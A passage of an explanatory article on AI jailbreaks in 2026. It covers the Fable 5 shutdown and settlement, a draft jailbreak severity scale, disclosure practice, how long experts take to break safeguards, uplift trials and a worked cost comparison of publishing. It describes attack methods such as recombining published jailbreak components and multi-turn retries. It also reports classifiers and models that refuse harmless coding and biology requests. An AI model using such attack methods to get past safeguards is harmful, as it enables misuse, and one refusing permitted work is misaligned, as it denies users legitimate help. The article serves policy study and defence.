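Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the public one, but the government knew who would be using Mythos. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

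The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

### The settlement and its cost

Anthropic had spent part of those weeks training a new classifier against Amazon's technique, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had been wrong to say the company couldn't fix this weakness, but right that trying would have drawbacks, as the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

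Fable 5 was already so cautious that security specialists had joked about it on launch day. Programmers now got an even more cautious version because of a technique that, according to Anthropic, offered nothing unavailable elsewhere. The company did not say how much false alarms increased. It reports that its later model, Fable 5.1, produces fewer of them than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

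According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If its testers thought the original safeguards were that good, the case for removing the model looks weaker, although strong safeguards can still have an important gap.

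Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It agreed to tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly and show them its reports on criminal misuse before publication. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

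Some of this built on testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, but there was now more pressure to agree. Someone familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would not want to cross the White House after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was, so Anthropic began developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It had published an early draft by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it.

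The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results.

| Question | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools or models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
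| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

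On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would get that rating, since several weaker models could do the same things. Officials who believed that it exposed Mythos's abilities would have given it a higher first score. The scale would have shown the two sides exactly what they disagreed about, but it would not have settled the disagreement, because the draft doesn't appoint anyone to do so.

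In an analysis published on 26 June, CNAS proposed that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. One of its four criteria was "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works on one question, on a conversation or on a long task by an agent. The UK institute's jailbreak, for example, worked well on single questions but much less reliably on long tasks. Anthropic's scale has no separate question about depth.

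A jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's first question can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly, but one that does so today rates zero because every security scanner can detect it. This is sensible for an old flaw that most people have repaired. It is less reassuring for new abilities, where a jailbreak could fall in severity merely because competitors had released equally dangerous models.

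For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. This is a weaker response than the withdrawal the government demanded over a much less serious finding. The company also announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

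### Pliny holds one back

One of the draft's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Pliny, who opposes such restrictions in principle, had spent years trying to produce and publish something close to this.

On 24 July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the risk of more model bans. Before June, a jailbreaker who published a working method could expect the developer to patch it and perhaps close an account. The June shutdown, which resulted from Amazon's private report rather than anything Pliny had posted, showed that everyone could lose the model, including the users Pliny wanted to free from its limits. Because Pliny did not release the method, the public could not check whether it worked.

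## Does publishing jailbreaks protect people or endanger them?

Pliny withheld the July jailbreak for fear of more model bans. The usual objection to publishing is that criminals can copy a working method before the developer blocks it. People who publish anyway reply that companies ignore private reports, that serious criminals don't need the help, and that a jailbroken chatbot reveals little that a web search would not. Testing since 2025 has made it possible to check these claims, some much better than others.

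### What happens after a private report

Reports lead to fixes most reliably when the tester already works with the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute found. OpenAI says it also dealt with every finding from four private testing organisations.

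OpenAI's automated red teaming found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards switched on. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the same attack completed none. This is good evidence that a developer can block a particular method once it has the details, although OpenAI was testing its own fix. Outsiders can't always check such fixes. After the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in the spring, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

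People without such a relationship have a much harder time. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that outsiders often can't reach anyone who would do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. Even FAR.AI says that the companies dispute how serious its findings are, choose their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act.

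Barton-Cooper had a worse experience in October 2025 after emailing xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for problems with its models. The email contained screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Someone at xAI may have read the report or acted on it, but a researcher who hears nothing more has no way to tell.

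Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried reporting within Google's products, as the company asks, and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Developers need to know the method to block its next use, so a report of a single bad answer is much less useful. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

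In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. The study covers what companies invite people to report, so it doesn't show how often they fix the flaws people report.

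Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies' silence is sometimes deliberate. Acknowledging a dangerous flaw creates a record that someone harmed later could use to argue that the company was negligent. The incentive is real, but they offer no evidence that it explains any particular unanswered email, and an overworked safety team could also fail to reply.

Public pressure seems to affect how a company treats reports of jailbreaks. After the government took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic set up a channel where anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks without signing a non-disclosure agreement. It doesn't pay, but researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks gives researchers none of these freedoms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the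 difference to the shutdown, since biological risks are no less severe. The difference may instead exist because biological findings are more dangerous to publish, but that wouldn't justify stopping a researcher from privately warning another developer.

### Why a language model is hard to patch

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix a flaw by finding the faulty lines, rewriting them, and checking that the same input no longer triggers it. But a language model's tendency to answer or refuse comes from billions of parameters acting together, so an engineer can't normally fix a jailbreak by finding and correcting a few of them.

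The developer instead collects examples of the attack and uses them to train the model to refuse, or to train a classifier to recognise the pattern. Either way, the system has to generalise from those examples. If it generalises too narrowly, a reworded attack gets past it, and if it generalises too broadly, it blocks harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon researchers' technique blocked harmless requests.

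Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. They are probably describing different tasks. A developer can often block a known method within days or weeks, but making a model resist methods nobody has thought of yet is a long research project. Blocking known methods is worthwhile even if that research never ends, so the reply is enough to undermine Google's reason for not taking reports.

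A repaired fault can also come back, because a new model may not have learned everything its predecessor did. OpenAI therefore retests old jailbreaks on new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks got the new model to produce an exploit that earned credit on ExploitBench, a test of attack-writing ability. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak report can improve only the next version.

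The best public figures on how long known methods keep working come from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays for jailbreaks and tests its catalogue of known methods against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these methods worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall is encouraging and fits Shen and colleagues' finding that most old prompts had stopped working by the end of 2023.

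The counts are hard to interpret beyond that. The June shutdown interrupted the test of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and 0DIN sells a scanner based on this kind of testing. More importantly, the counts don't show when Anthropic learned of each method, so readers can't tell a fix that followed a report from a general improvement in the model. The time between a report and a working fix would settle the argument about private disclosure, but companies rarely publish it.

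### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. By the time the report was published, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

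Individual times vary widely around the average. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", which is fair, since a lucky first guess could shorten a test by hours. But luck is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference between subjects on the same model, and companies had built extra defences for biology and little else.

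Davies also reports that more capable models are not automatically harder to break. In data from a Gray Swan contest, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Safeguards improve because companies spend money on them, so private reports and public embarrassment can make a difference if they change a company's priorities.

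The newest figures mostly concern cybersecurity, where the institute has continued to succeed quickly:

| Model | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in the 2025 comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later model in the 2025 comparison | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | A few hours for single questions, about two more days for agents |
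| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The table doesn't establish a trend or show that progress has stopped, because the tests covered different systems and the institute's access varied. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this information. The Fable 5 jailbreak also worked poorly in long attacks, whereas some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. The institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks.

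FAR.AI tested the same generation of models and got a seemingly opposite result. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend to find one. Finding one would cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cybersecurity alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

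The institute broke both of those models, but it employs specialists who invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's toolkit mostly imitates an attacker who combines published tricks without much skill. Together the results suggest that the best safeguards now stop most published attacks, but experts can still break them. Developers can choose whether to block the published attacks, since FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

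Later tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, support the same conclusion. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the work, and found none. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then tried to block those jailbreaks. Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused a fixed set of hostile prompts about severe biological dangers 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI doesn't give a time for the institute to break Astra, so the time for GPT-5.6 remains the more useful warning.

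Anthropic reported a similar improvement between its own models. In automated tests where the attacker had 400 turns and could go back after a refusal, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. At that point, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the released system on more realistic tasks. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

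Safeguards that stop more attacks can also stop more legitimate work. When SecureBio tested biological requests, Astra refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A working biologist would notice if about one in twenty harmless requests were refused.

### Whether the answers are any use

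Early research concentrated on whether people could get an answer from a model, which is only the first step in a crime. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 92 people of varied backgrounds write jailbreaks by hand. They often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested models without the layers of defence that the best ones have today. It also didn't measure whether the answers enabled anyone to do more harm.

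As safeguards get stronger, jailbreaks become harder to find, but each successful one becomes more dangerous to publish. When a beginner could write a jailbreak in an afternoon, posting one saved other people a little time. A method that takes a government's specialists several hours to invent is much rarer, and posting it gives beginners something they probably couldn't have made themselves.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues tested this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. Answers to these questions are easier to check than a bomb recipe. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but some reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 92%. A person who used one to get dangerous instructions might have received fluent instructions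 that didn't work.

The best current jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capability. The UK AI Security Institute found that models under its universal jailbreaks gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. OpenAI ran CyberGym with blocking turned off to measure how the strongest universal jailbreak from its automated search affected capability. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Specialists selected these attacks because they worked well, so the average prompt on a forum may not be as good, but a determined criminal would also look for the best one.

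Pliny's examples from Fable 5 show how much the danger of publishing a jailbreak depends on what is published. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to check whether the examples were real and whether they revealed anything new.

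### Trials with beginners

The direct way to measure uplift is to give similar people the same task, let some of them use a model, and compare the results. In one study, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without the relevant expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet. The uncertainty range was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

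Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the other group did. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the other group would have. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't give the underlying success rates, so the practical size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying one out. A trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people with the models did somewhat better on most of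 the individual tasks, and so few people finished the core series that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The two trials are compatible, because a model can help someone write a plan that they lack the manual skill to carry out. The British institute has seen beginners succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavier use may not have caused that success, since more diligent participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. The two trials also used models more than a year older than current ones, and models have improved quickly at diagnosing failed experiments in the institute's own tests.

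Both trials compare a model with the internet, so they don't measure what a jailbreak adds. Someone deciding whether to publish a jailbreak needs to compare a jailbroken commercial model with everything else an attacker could use, including uncensored models.

### What people can get without a jailbreak

Van hamme's *Jailbreaking* builds a sceptical case on that comparison. Van hamme writes that "Companies do not care about jailbreaking" and can't entirely disagree with them. Van hamme argues that attackers take the easiest route, and that running an uncensored model on their own computer is easier than constantly fighting a company's filters because they only have to change the model once. Van hamme also argues that a successful jailbreak gives people little they couldn't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities.

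The article is undated but cites nothing later than 2024, and Van hamme expected the situation to change as models became more capable. Parts of it are now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic evidently care about jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has delayed products because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. The unanswered email to xAI and the 10-minute jailbreaks on other subjects suggest that Van hamme's claim is still partly true elsewhere.

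The argument about uncensored models has held up better. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, so jailbreaking a closed model gives an attacker at most a few months' lead in cyber abilities, and no advantage on forbidden tasks that last year's models could do. Anthropic made a similar argument about the flaw that took Fable 5 offline.

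A few months can still be valuable. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know that an ability exists but most attackers can't yet use it. A company can use that time to repair software that the new models can attack. Anthropic also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A jailbreak that fully exposed those abilities in Fable would end the buffer on the day somebody posted it.

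Criminals' behaviour is also some evidence against the sceptics' view. The sellers that Trend Micro studied mostly resold jailbroken commercial models, even though these were hard to keep working, which suggests that their customers noticed a difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. This shows that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not how much the answers have helped them or whether an open model would have done just as well.

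### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these findings bear on a decision to publish. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in one company's model. The extra harm before the company blocks it is roughly:

misuse attempts per day × share that succeed only because of the jailbreak × days until a fix

Suppose that if the tester publishes the jailbreak, people use it in 100 misuse attempts a day, and the embarrassed company blocks it in 5 days. If the tester reports it privately, only people who discover it independently can use it, and they make 2 attempts a day. A responsive company fixes a private report in 60 days, while an unresponsive one takes 400. In both cases, 10% of the attempts succeed and would have failed without the jailbreak.

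| What the tester does | Extra successes, responsive company | Extra successes, unresponsive company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 100 × 10% × 5 = 50 | 100 × 10% × 5 = 50 |
| Reports privately and never publishes | 2 × 10% × 60 = 12 | 2 × 10% × 400 = 80 |
| Reports privately and publishes after 90 days | 2 × 10% × 60 = 12 | (2 × 10% × 90) + 50 = 68 |

With these numbers, publishing multiplies the daily misuse by 50, so it reduces harm only if it makes the fix more than 50 times as fast. The company takes 5 days to fix a public jailbreak, so the tester should publish at once only if the company would take more than 250 days to fix one reported privately.

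The 10% multiplies every figure in the table, so it affects how much the choice of policy matters but not which policy is better. If an uncensored model would work just as well for the attackers, the share falls towards zero, and so does the harm from every policy. Smaller benefits, such as warning customers or letting other researchers check the fix, could then be reason enough to publish. If the share is high and the harm is a disease outbreak, a wrong guess about the number of days could be disastrous.

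The break-even point also depends on how secret the method is. Suppose criminals already trade it and make 40 attempts a day. Publishing then multiplies misuse by only two and a half, and is the better choice if a private fix would take more than about 12 days. This is the strongest argument for publishing a jailbreak that is already circulating, but it doesn't apply to one that a specialist has just invented.

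A deadline does fairly well in both columns. It works as well as silence when the company is responsive and better than silence when it isn't, though immediate publication is better still if the company is unresponsive. A tester who can't tell whether the company will respond should prefer a deadline unless they think the chance of being ignored is higher than about two in three. The table also leaves out the pressure a deadline puts on the company.

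The calculation leaves out other companies' models. Many attacks in Gray Swan's contests worked on several of them, so publishing after one company's fix could expose another's customers. The tester would have to warn every affected developer before the deadline, but some bounty agreements don't clearly allow this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that such agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers alert governments and other developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms.

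### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of private reporting should reconsider if it turns out that companies leave most reported methods working for many months, or that criminals usually have them before the tester does. A researcher says the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it "resolved", but one such case can't show what is usual.

The case for immediate publication would be weaker if misuse rose sharply whenever someone posted a universal jailbreak, or if companies fixed private reports nearly as fast as public ones. Developers could investigate both by searching their records for a method's first appearance, counting the accounts that used it before and after publication, and noting when it stopped working. They could publish the totals without revealing the prompts.

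For Van hamme and other sceptics, the telling experiment would compare three groups of beginners, one using a jailbroken leading model, one the best uncensored model and one only the internet. The task would have to be a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. If the first two groups did equally well, jailbreaking a closed model would matter much less than companies and governments assume. If the group with the jailbroken model did much better, that would show that closed models' safeguards were withholding help that criminals couldn't easily get elsewhere.

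A central body like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed could supply some of the missing records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such a body to also grade reports and publish how long each company takes to fix the reported flaws. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The center can set a publication date, but participation by companies is voluntary.
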